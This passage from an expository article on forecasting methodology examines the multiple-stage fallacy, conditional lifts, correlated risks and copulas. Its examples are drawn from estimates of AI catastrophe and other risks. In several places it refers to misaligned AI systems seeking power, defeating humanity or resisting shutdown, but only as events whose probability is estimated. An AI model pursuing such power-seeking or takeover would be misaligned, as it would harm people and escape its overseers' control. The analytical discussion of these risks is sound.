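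According to a 2023 argument, this kind of mistake matters more than neglected routes to the outcome. Estimates for several stages often depend on the same general belief. For example, someone who thinks institutions usually resist bad incentives will give low probabilities both to strong incentives for building dangerous AI and to the damage that follows. To condition properly on strong incentives, this person has to assume they exist and also become less confident in the general belief. This is harder when forecasters disagree. If the early stages go the way a more worried colleague predicted, the colleague's views on the later stages deserve more weight, even if the forecaster doesn't understand the reasons for them.

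A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether somebody has made this mistake. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%).
- Better methods fail too (30%).
- People do not shut the AI down after a near miss (40%).
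- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier failures. An alignment researcher answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying so doesn't mean the blogger had updated far enough.

The calculation shows how much the estimate depends on this dispute, but not who is right. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, so the better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising their chance of failure to 50%, and the chance that nobody shuts the AI down to 60%, would bring the total to 6.5%.

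### Drift toward the middle

People are often reluctant to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Multiplication turns a little caution at each stage into a large error. Six stages at 95% each multiply to 74%, but if a forecaster says 85% for each, the product is 38%. With ten stages, the same caution lowers the product from 60% to 20%.

People who know about the multiple-stage fallacy may still commit it. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the premises in a three-premise version of its argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he suspected that the fallacy had made his numbers too low.

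However, drift toward the middle lowers the total only if most of the stages really are likely, and even then one unlikely stage can reverse the effect. Suppose the true probability is 95% for each of five stages and 5% for a sixth. The correct product is 3.9%. A cautious forecaster who says 85% and 15% instead gets 6.7%, which is too high, because overestimating the unlikely stage raises the product more than underestimating the other five lowers it.

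The direction of the error also depends on whether the stages lead to disaster or to safety. The reply to Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who divides humanity's survival into a hundred years and cautiously assigns a 99% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of catastrophe, even though the forecaster may know nothing in particular about any of those years.

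Carlsmith tried to check for such effects by restating his argument in positive terms, with premises such as "it won't be possible and financially feasible" to build the systems. But he set the probability of each positive premise at 100% minus his number for the negative one, so the two versions had to agree and the exercise could not have revealed them. He himself thought it would do little to remove bias.

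### Routes that skip a stage

A product of stages gives the probability that the outcome happens *and* every stage happens on the way. If the outcome can happen without some of them, the product is too low. The definition of conditional probability shows by how much:

P(U) = P(all stages and U) / P(all stages | U).

If every stage occurs in 80% of the cases where U occurs, for example, the forecaster has to divide the product by 0.8.

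Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound, because somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios outside his premises, so the six premises cover roughly 70% to 85% of the risk he had in mind. That seems reasonable, because most of the premises would almost have to be true if the catastrophe happened. For example, AI systems can't take over the world unless someone is able to build them, and a takeover would very probably do a trillion dollars of damage.

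Omitted routes to catastrophe matter more when people use an estimate to answer a broader question than it was made for. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misalignment at 2.6% and the risk from misuse at 8%, so anyone who took the first figure as his estimate of the total risk from AI would miss most of it.

Arbital's example of a skipped stage is weaker. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the endgame never took place. But if the stage means getting through the convention, a candidate with enough delegates is almost certain to pass it. Silver's mistake there was setting the conditional probability too low, rather than leaving out a separate route.

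### Adding stages

Someone who wants a low number can get one by dividing the path into more stages, but only if they give the new stages probabilities that are too low. If a forecaster splits a stage with a 65% chance into two equally likely parts, each part must get about 81% to keep the total unchanged, because 0.81 × 0.81 is roughly 0.65. The forecaster might give the parts lower numbers because 65% feels like a reasonable answer to any hard question.

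One way to test this is to estimate the same outcome with different numbers of stages, as Carlsmith did. His short version has three premises: feasibility at 65%, difficulty at 35%, and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale at 20%. Their product is 4.6%, slightly lower than with six premises. If having more premises had lowered his estimate, using fewer should have raised it.

But Carlsmith had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and admits he was used to thinking in those terms. A better test would give different versions to different people, as laboratory experiments on the layout of trees do.

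### The case for multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so correct conditional probabilities always give the correct product. The "fallacy" is a mistake in the conditional probabilities, or in treating a stage as necessary when it isn't. As Carlsmith points out, some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the final probability directly can easily overlook that. Bias in multiplying stages doesn't show that another method is better.

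People can also err in the opposite direction. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, although adding details cannot make it more likely. Bentham's Bulldog used this point in his defence. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities is less likely to make that mistake.

Trump's nomination is also weak evidence against the method. Events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty. According to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later thought that 2% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". A forecaster who said 12% gave the nomination six times the probability that Silver did, so the result favors that forecaster by six to one, which is some evidence but comes from only one event. The case also became famous because the forecast failed, and people rarely go back to a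 low estimate for something that then didn't happen.

According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted that the early forecasts were overconfident and said the main problem may have been relying on educated guesses instead of a statistical model. He didn't blame multiplication. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and argued that the data had long pointed toward Trump. On this account, Silver would have done better with the same six stages if he had based their probabilities on the polls.

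Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method therefore goes too far, but his criticism suggests a useful check. A forecaster can start near the end of the path and ask whether the remaining probability seems right. In Carlsmith's tree, once AI systems have sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of existential catastrophe is 40% × 95%, or 38%. Anyone who would put the chance much higher at that point should raise the later probabilities before trusting the overall estimate of 5%.

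### Ten stages to transformative AI by 2043

A much longer chain concerns the arrival of a technology rather than a catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* for a contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. They interpreted the contest's definition strictly, requiring AI to be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of robot bodies and a share of training costs.

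| Stage | Probability, given the stages above it |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
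| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Ten equal stages would each need a probability of 79% for the product to reach even 10%. But they argued that they had avoided the fallacy, because their stages didn't assume a particular technology and their probabilities were truly conditional. For example, they expected chip factories to be built much faster in a world close to AGI than they are today. They also thought that AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because countries and workers would feel threatened.

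The order of the stages is a problem because, if cheap robots and a vastly larger chip industry already exist before 2043, a war or depression has little left to derail. The last five stages make sense only if the first five describe what would happen without such disruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that a different order might be better in places, but didn't pursue it. Taken literally, the first five stages alone give 1.1%, so this problem could lower their estimate by a factor of up to 2.7, which isn't enough to explain the whole gap between their estimate and the judges'.

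None of the stages can be judged conclusively yet, but the estimates for the software stages look less plausible now than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought then that AI algorithms lacked something fundamental. They noted that self-driving cars had not affected the job market for taxi drivers and that radiologists were still in demand. Driverless taxis now operate commercially in several American cities, which the two had said would not surprise them, and AI agents do a wide range of programming and office work.

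The learning stage reflects the concern that an AI might need 20 to 30 years of practice, as a person does. Today's models learned mostly from recorded text and practice tasks run in parallel, so the 40% estimate now looks low.

The stage about costs had the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> calculations per second. Running an AGI at that rate would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times cheaper in time, so most of the savings had to come from software that needs far less computation than a brain. Growiec and Prettner report that the efficiency of AI algorithms has recently improved much faster than Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware. Today's agents cost a tiny fraction of those amounts to run, although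 they can't yet do nearly all human work.

If a forecaster today gave 90% to algorithms, 90% to learning and 70% to costs, and kept the other seven numbers, the total would rise from 0.4% to 5.9%, or to 16% without the five stages about derailment. Other forecasts are far higher. As of April 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of transformative AI was 2032, according to Growiec and Prettner. Definitions of the milestone differ, though, and the one used here is demanding because it requires AI to do nearly all work, including manual work, at $25 an hour.

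### Four components and a second path

Growiec and Prettner use a shorter tree to estimate what people informally call p(doom), in their case the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It has four components:

- p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p<sub>2</sub> is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
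- p<sub>3</sub> is the probability that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing at that point.
- p<sub>4</sub> is the probability that, if its goals are aligned at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

Two paths lead to doom, one through goals that are wrong from the start and the other through goals that go wrong later:

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) × p<sub>4</sub>.

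The factor (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) makes the paths mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities is correct. A tree with only the first path would omit the possibility that an AI starts out with good goals and loses them.

| Illustration | Arrival | Takeover | Misaligned at first | Goes wrong later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Arrival certain, takeover avoidable | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
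| Takeover likely, alignment easy | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| AI progress slow and safe | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four components, so they chose these numbers to match totals given by well-known people or groups. The table therefore shows that people can agree on a total of around 20% for very different reasons, but it isn't evidence about the risk itself. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the total in every row, but preventing misalignment at the start would reduce it much less if goals are likely to go wrong later. With all four components at 50%, preventing initial misalignment would reduce the total only from 19% to 12.5%.

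The equal-odds row also shows how much the estimate depends on the tree's shape. Someone who knows nothing and assigns 50% at every split gets 19% from this tree and 1.6% from Silver's six stages.

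## Conditional lifts: how much one event raises the probability of catastrophe

Instead of multiplying out a whole path, a forecaster can ask how much a single event would change the probability of catastrophe. The usual measure is the conditional lift. The lift of an event c is the probability of the ultimate question U given c, divided by its probability before anyone knows whether c will happen:

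lift(c) = P(U|c) / P(U).

In the war example, catastrophe has a probability of 5% given war and 0.95% overall, so the lift is about 5.3. A lift of 1 means that conditioning on c leaves the probability of U unchanged, and a lift below 1 means that it lowers that probability.

McCaslin and colleagues call this ratio the relative risk. In medicine, that term usually means the risk with c divided by the risk *without* it. In the war example, that is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. Someone who confuses the two and multiplies 0.95% by 10 gets 9.5%, almost twice the correct 5%.

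The lift also equals P(c|U) / P(c), the probability of c in futures that end in catastrophe divided by its probability across all futures. War has a probability of 53% given catastrophe and 10% overall, so its lift is again 5.3.

### How large a lift can be

In a coherent set of estimates, P(c) × P(U|c) is never more than P(U). Dividing both sides by P(U) × P(c) gives a ceiling:

lift(c) ≤ 1 / P(c).

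A war with a 10% chance of happening can therefore have a lift of at most 10, and reaches 10 only if catastrophe never happens without war. The maximum is 2 for an event with a 50% chance and 100 for an event with a 1% chance. It is inconsistent to give an event both a 30% chance and a lift of 10.

The lift also can't exceed 1/P(U), because P(U|c) can't exceed 100%. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, no event can have a lift above 4.

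By the law of total probability, the lifts of c and not-c, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 1. Therefore

lift(not c) = (1 − P(c) × lift(c)) / (1 − P(c)).

In the war example, this is (1 − 0.526) / 0.9, or about 0.53. For a given probability of war, the more war raises the risk, the more peace must lower it.

An event with a low lift can be as informative as one with a high lift. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives two examples, each with an event that has a 20% chance of happening. A sceptic who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1% would raise that estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. A worried participant who puts the risk at 25% would lower that estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The lifts are 3.4 and 0.25, but in both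 cases learning whether the event happened would remove roughly 5% to 10% of the person's uncertainty.

### When to multiply by a lift

Multiplying the baseline by the lift is correct only once c has happened. The 0.95% baseline already includes a 10% chance of war, so someone who multiplies it by 5.3 because war looks possible is treating that 10% chance as a certainty.

Suppose tensions rise and the chance of war doubles to 20%. The probability of catastrophe then rises only to 1.4%. The lift of war falls from 5.3 to 3.6, because the probability of catastrophe given war is still 5% but the baseline is higher. A published lift therefore goes out of date whenever the chance of the event changes, so it is safer to publish P(U|c) as well.

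### The lifts in the conditional trees study

For each question in their study of extinction from AI, McCaslin and colleagues calculated every superforecaster's lift and averaged the results. The table lists the four events they later examined in combination. The last column gives the ceiling that the event's average probability would imply.

| Event | Average lift | Average probability of the event | Implied ceiling |
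|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of civic and financial life by 2030 | 13.4 | 16% | 6.3 |
| AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, and the response is weak | 23.2 | 6% | 17 |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 1.9 | 39% | 2.6 |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2.4 | 38% | 2.6 |

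The first two averages are above their ceilings, but it's possible that no individual broke the rule. The ceiling applies to one person's lift and that same person's probability for the event, so an average of lifts can exceed it.

For the first event, the cause is the superforecaster who gave it a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That is a lift of 100, well below this person's ceiling of 200. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but their lifts averaged about 1. Three of them would not change their estimates of extinction risk, and one would lower it. The average of all eight lifts is roughly 13.4, which is far from any individual forecaster's lift.

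If the other seven had left their estimates unchanged, the group's average risk would have risen from 0.25% to about 1.5%. Averaging the probabilities before dividing would then give a lift of 6 instead of 13.4.

The outlier's opinion was also unstable. In the quick screening round about two months earlier, the outlier's answers to the same wording made the first event worth 1.8% of the maximum value of information, compared with 25% later. The conditional probabilities from the two rounds had a correlation of only 0.2 across all the questions for 2030, but 0.92 for the later questions. A single respondent also accounts for the second event's high score, but that score was about the same in both rounds, so the 23.2 at least reflects a more stable opinion.

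Lifts are a poor way to compare people who start from different baselines. The experts in the study put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the five who considered the first event had an average lift of 1.9. Multiplying the two averages, as the study does for a rough estimate, implies that the event would raise the experts' estimate by about 15 percentage points. The superforecasters' lift was much larger, but it would raise their estimate by only about 3 points because their baseline was much lower.

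### Why lifts do not multiply

The four lifts in the table multiply to about 1,400. Multiplying the superforecasters' baseline of 0.25% by this product gives a 354% chance of extinction. The inflated averages explain only part of the excess, because even with the first two lifts reduced to their ceilings, the product is about 475 and the probability 119%.

One reason is that events can carry the same information. Suppose that governments evacuate their embassies if and only if war breaks out. The evacuation then has the same lift as the war, 5.3. Someone who already knows about the war learns nothing from the evacuation, so the probability of catastrophe is still 5%. Multiplying the two lifts would wrongly give a combined lift of 28 and a probability of 26%.

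Lifts can fail to multiply even when the events are unrelated. Suppose two independent wars each have a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, and nothing else could cause one. The total risk is about 1%. If one war breaks out, the risk rises to about 5.5%, so each war has a lift of about 5.5. Multiplying the two lifts gives about 30, but if both wars break out, the risk is 9.75%, a lift of only 9.8. The lifts don't multiply because the second war adds its own risk without making the first more dangerous.

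The lift of two events together is

lift(c and d) = P(c and d|U) / P(c and d).

This equals lift(c) × lift(d) if c and d are independent both overall and among the futures that end in U. (More generally, the two are equal if any association between c and d is as strong among the futures that end in U as it is overall.) The two wars meet only the first condition. In a future that ends in catastrophe, if one war did not happen, the other must have, so the wars are not independent among those futures.

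Both conditions hold when a catastrophe requires two independent safeguards to fail. If each fails 10% of the time and a catastrophe follows whenever both do, each failure has a lift of 10 and the two together have a lift of 100. Lifts multiply for these failures, which a fault tree would join with an AND gate, but not for the wars, which it would join with an OR gate.

Using odds instead of probabilities prevents results above 100%. The corresponding factor is the likelihood ratio, P(c|U) / P(c|not U). Converting the four average lifts to likelihood ratios and multiplying gives about an 80% chance of extinction. But that calculation is valid only if the events are independent of each other both in futures with extinction and in futures without it, and nobody has shown that they are.

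A forecaster can always multiply if each new factor takes account of the earlier events:

lift(c and d) = lift(c) × P(U|c and d) / P(U|c).

The made-up vaccination example in the first section worked this way, since its factor of 3.5 for exposure applied to someone already known to be vaccinated. Asking about c and d separately does not supply the second factor. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *Roots of Disagreement* that it didn't ask participants how the events were correlated, so it doesn't know how people would update if several of them happened.

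### What the superforecasters said about combinations

McCaslin and colleagues did ask. When seven of the superforecasters judged all sixteen combinations of the four events, the results were far from 1,400.

| What happens | Lift | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| Pathogens feasible and mass deaths from AI, whatever happens with the other two | 6.6 | 6.2% |
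| All four events | 10.7 | about 10% |

The superforecasters gave the pair in the middle row a 2.8% chance, so its lift has a ceiling of about 35. Multiplying the separate lifts from the main survey gives 44, which is above that ceiling.

Overlap between the events doesn't explain the whole difference between the two surveys, because the baseline also changed. It had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% by the second survey, mainly because one forecaster had gone from 1% to 4.2%. A 10% chance of extinction is a 40-fold lift from the old baseline but only about an 11-fold lift from the new one.

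The researchers also averaged people's probabilities for each combination, and for extinction given that combination, then calculated the group's baseline and lifts from those averages instead of averaging each person's lift. This method gives the most influence to people who think extinction fairly likely.

### A lift is not a causal effect

A lift measures how much someone should change a forecast after learning that an event has happened, not how much the event itself changes the risk.

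One of the questions from McCaslin and colleagues was whether the world will still have no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning no system that is both highly capable and apparently safe. Among the superforecasters, a "yes" had an average lift of 0.8, so they considered extinction slightly *less* likely in that case. The researchers suggest that this is because a world without aligned AGI in 2070 is probably a world without any AGI. On that explanation, the lift does not imply that failing to make AGI safe would protect humanity.

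Statisticians write P(U|do(c)) for the probability of U if somebody brings c about, and P(U|c) for the probability of U given that c happened. The difference matters most when c is a decision. The pseudonymous blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In October 2022, play-money markets gave a 6% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year, and a 5% chance that NATO would declare a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. They gave an 18% chance of a launch if NATO did declare one, a lift of 3. From these three probabilities, Dynomight calculated a 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone.

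Dynomight thinks the prices probably mean that a no-fly zone would triple the risk, because NATO and Russian planes might fight each other, but points out that the declaration might instead reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to take other risks. The following made-up numbers produce the same prices even though the no-fly zone has no effect on the risk.

| NATO's leaders | Probability | Chance that they declare a no-fly zone | Chance of a nuclear launch, with or without the zone |
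|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Cautious | 80% | 0% | 3% |

The overall chance of a launch is 20% × 18% + 80% × 3%, or 6%. Only aggressive leaders declare a no-fly zone, so a declaration raises the forecast to 18%. But a cautious government that declared one would still face a 3% risk. Market prices alone can't show whether this explanation or the one about fighting planes is correct.

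The causation can also run backwards. In another of Dynomight's examples, a climate treaty is more likely to become law if rising emissions have already frightened voters, so the treaty can be a sign of high emissions without causing them.

Forecasting sites sometimes encourage readers to interpret conditional lifts as causal effects. When Metaculus introduced paired questions about an outcome with and without some earlier event, it called them a step toward understanding "the impact of particular events and policy decisions".

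### From a conditional forecast to policy advice

In July 2024, after US President Joe Biden did badly in a debate with Donald Trump, *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden* combined forecasts from four sites to estimate the Democrats' chance of winning with each possible nominee. It concluded that replacing Biden would add about ten percentage points to that chance. Silver used the heading "Markets think Biden should drop out" to make a similar point.

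But the futures in which the party kept Biden differed from those in which it replaced him in more than the choice of candidate. Biden was more likely to stay if he recovered and won the next debate, which would also have made him more likely to win the election. The post's guess was that this made his chances look one or two points too high relative to the others', which would strengthen the case for replacing him. A replacement might also look too strong, because the party would be more likely to choose someone who had just beaten the other candidates in some contest. The market prices do not show how large either bias was, so the ten points are weaker evidence for replacing Biden than they appear.

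The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using such comparisons to make decisions. Under his system, futarchy, voters would choose the goals and conditional markets would determine the policies. People would bet on the outcome of each option and get their money back if that option was not chosen. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gives the example of comparing the probability of war if US troops move with the probability if they do not.

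In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight later raised a stronger objection, that conditional prices can be misleading even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

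Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes should pay more for B. They will win if B always lands heads, since its price will rise, and get their money back if it always lands tails, since its price will fall. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to about 90% when a user of the betting site Manifold tried this with the truth about B due a day before the close.

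Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix the problem if the organizer cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two people may disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases. Since both get refunds in those cases, they have no reason to bet differently, and the price can't reflect their disagreement.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased, but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the right moment is uncertain, the market could offer "wait" as an option each time. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise adopt. This should give good estimates of what happens without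 a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

These remedies may work for a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive next week, but they are little help with events in a tree that ends in 2100. A forecast made today about a decision in 2040 leaves years for new information to arrive in between, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Making the decision at random is also unrealistic for choices such as whether NATO imposes a no-fly zone, which is Dynomight's example. For distant events, Dynomight seems right to advise treating conditional forecasts like observational statistics, as useful but inconclusive evidence about what causes what.

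## Correlated branches and extremes that occur together

Lifts often don't multiply because the events in a tree tend to happen together. One common reason is a shared cause, which raises the probability of several branches at once. For example, a breakdown in relations between the great powers would make nuclear war more likely and a pandemic harder to contain. A forecaster who treats such risks as independent can estimate the danger too high or too low, depending on what counts as the catastrophe.

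### Five risks with a shared cause

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a "bad world", in which institutions work poorly and each of five risks has a 30% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Within either world the risks are independent. The overall chance of each risk is 10% × 30% + 90% × 2%, or 4.8%.

| How many of the five happen | With the shared cause | If all five were independent at 4.8% |
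|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| One | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Two | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Three or more | 1.64% | 0.10% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.0% with the shared cause and 21.8% under independence. The chance of three or more is 16 times as high with the shared cause, and the chance of all five is about 1 in 4,100 instead of 1 in 3.9 million. The average number of catastrophes is 0.24 in both columns, because each risk has the same overall probability in both. The shared cause concentrates the catastrophes in fewer futures, so more futures have none and more have several.

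With two events, this follows from a simple identity:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, anything that raises the chance that A and B both happen must lower the chance that at least one of them happens. A shared cause that raises every risk has the same two effects with any number of events, provided each event's overall probability stays fixed.

The error from assuming independence therefore depends on how many of the five it would take to end civilisation. If any one would be enough, assuming independence makes the total almost five percentage points too high. If it would take three, the same assumption leaves out nearly all of the danger.

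A small correlation is enough to do this. In the example, the correlation coefficient between any two of the risks is 0.15, which an analyst might round down to zero.

A forecaster can still multiply probabilities by updating them after each event, as in the example of Trump's nomination. The chance of the first risk is 4.8%. If it happens, the probability of being in the bad world rises from 10% to 62.5%, and the chance of the second risk rises to 19.5%. After two risks have happened, the bad world is 96% likely and the chance of the third is 29%. It is easier to make the shared cause the first split in the tree, because the risks are then independent within each branch and the forecaster can multiply their probabilities without updating.

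Risks can also be dependent because they share an unknown, such as how well governments would cope with an unprecedented emergency. If governments handled the first such emergency badly, a sensible forecaster would become more worried about all the others, even if the emergencies were physically unrelated. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, treat dependence as a property of a person's beliefs. On this view, two people can reasonably disagree about whether risks are dependent, as in the earlier example of the two crises.

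One event can directly make another more likely. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* repeats an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg about the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A tree for runway collisions that used the average failure rate of that precaution would have left out this connection. The same page suggests that climate change might raise international tensions and set off a race to build AI. Splitting the tree on a shared cause doesn't capture this kind of dependence, so the second event needs probabilities conditional on whether the first happens.

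### A common parent node

In a Bayesian network, the bad world is a "parent" node with an arrow to each of the five risks. The network needs eleven numbers: the probability of the bad world and two conditional probabilities for each risk. Listing a probability for every combination of the five risks would take 31 numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that simpler models of cyber risk often miss such dependencies.

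The difficulty comes when a risk has many parents, because its table of probabilities becomes too large to fill in. One shortcut that Werner and colleagues describe is the "noisy-OR" gate, which assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself and that the causes don't strengthen or weaken each other. An expert then gives one number per cause, plus a "leak" for causes that the model leaves out. If a war would produce a famine with 30% probability, a volcanic eruption with 20%, and everything else with 2%, the chance of famine when both the war and the eruption happen is

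1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 45%.

Zagorecki and Druzdzel tested this in an experiment that Werner and colleagues summarise. Participants used a simulation to see how three causes affected an imaginary rock that could defy gravity, then estimated the probabilities in different formats. Their estimates were most accurate when they answered noisy-OR questions with a leak, and least accurate when they estimated the conditional probabilities directly. The simulated causes may have suited the noisy-OR format, though. A noisy-OR gate would do badly for a war and an eruption if the war had already destroyed the food reserves needed after the eruption.

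### The beta factor

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. It burned cables that served several emergency cooling systems, so systems that were supposed to back each other up failed together. Nobody had included a candle fire as a branch in a scenario tree. Engineers can't list every such cause, but they can allow for them as a group.

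The beta-factor model, which came out of reactor safety work in the 1970s, does this with a single number. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its backup. Suppose each of two backups fails once in 1,000 demands, so q = 0.001, and beta is 0.1. Then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about one in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent gives one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term.

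If failures were independent, adding a third identical backup would lower the probability that all of them fail from one in a million to one in a billion. But the real probability would stay at about one in 10,000, because the shared cause disables all three. Halving beta would halve the risk. Engineers can do that by buying the backups from different manufacturers, putting them in separate rooms and having different people maintain them.

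The model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup. Its main weakness for forecasting is that it needs a value for beta. Engineers can estimate one from records of pumps and valves failing together, but Rasmussen's team had few such records in the early 1970s and sometimes just took the geometric mean of the answers for independent and for completely dependent failures. For one in a million and one in 1,000, as here, that gives about one in 32,000, and there is no particular reason why it should be right. Forecasters of global catastrophes have even less data. Still, multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards assumes that beta is zero, and that assumption also needs a reason.

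### Copulas and tail dependence

Many branches depend on quantities, such as how many people a pandemic kills or how much of a harvest fails. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. To build one, the modeller replaces each value with its percentile, so a harvest loss that is worse than 99% of possible losses becomes 0.99. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every quantity, so the copula describes only how the quantities move together. The modeller can therefore estimate each quantity's distribution separately and then join them.

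This separation is useful because a correlation coefficient leaves out a lot. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, describes ordinary linear correlation as a natural measure for risks with a normal distribution or a closely related one. Catastrophic risks seldom have such distributions. For yes-or-no events, the range of possible correlations is also limited: if one event has a 1% chance and another 10%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even if the first never happens without the second.

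Two quantities can also have the same correlation and behave very differently at the extremes. The measure for this is tail dependence. For two quantities X and Y, the upper tail dependence is

λ = lim<sub>u→1</sub> P(Y is above its u-th quantile | X is above its u-th quantile).

Tail dependence concerns the chance that Y is worse than 99% of its possible values when X is worse than 99% of its own. The two quantities are tail dependent if this chance settles at a number above zero as both thresholds rise to 99.9%, 99.99% and so on.

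The Gaussian copula, which comes from the normal distribution, has a tail dependence of zero for any correlation below 1. The Student t copula has a positive tail dependence that varies with its "degrees of freedom", as the textbook chapter *Copulas* explains. Fewer degrees of freedom give a higher tail dependence. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is about 0.25.

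| Given that X is above this percentile | Chance that Y is too, if independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0.5, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The zero in the limit is a little misleading, because at the 99th percentile the Gaussian copula still makes a joint extreme 13 times as likely as independence would. The two copulas give fairly similar results for one-in-twenty events but differ more as the events get rarer. For a pair of one-in-1,000 extremes, the chance of both is about 1 in 18,000 under the Gaussian copula and about 1 in 3,800 under the t copula. Forecasts of catastrophe are mostly about such extremes, but ordinary data contain too few of them to distinguish the two copulas easily.

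The t copula can be interpreted as the result of a shared cause. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, start by describing the distribution behind it as a mixture of normal distributions. This distribution can be produced by drawing two correlated normal numbers and multiplying both by the same random factor. The factor is usually moderate, but occasionally it is large, and then both numbers are likely to be extreme. A large factor represents a turbulent period in which everything varies more widely. Because the factor is shared, the t copula has some tail dependence (about 0.08 with four degrees of freedom) even when the correlation is zero.

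A standard t copula uses the same degrees of freedom for every pair of quantities and treats extreme good outcomes the same way as extreme bad ones. Demarta and McNeil constructed versions that relax these restrictions but have more parameters to estimate.

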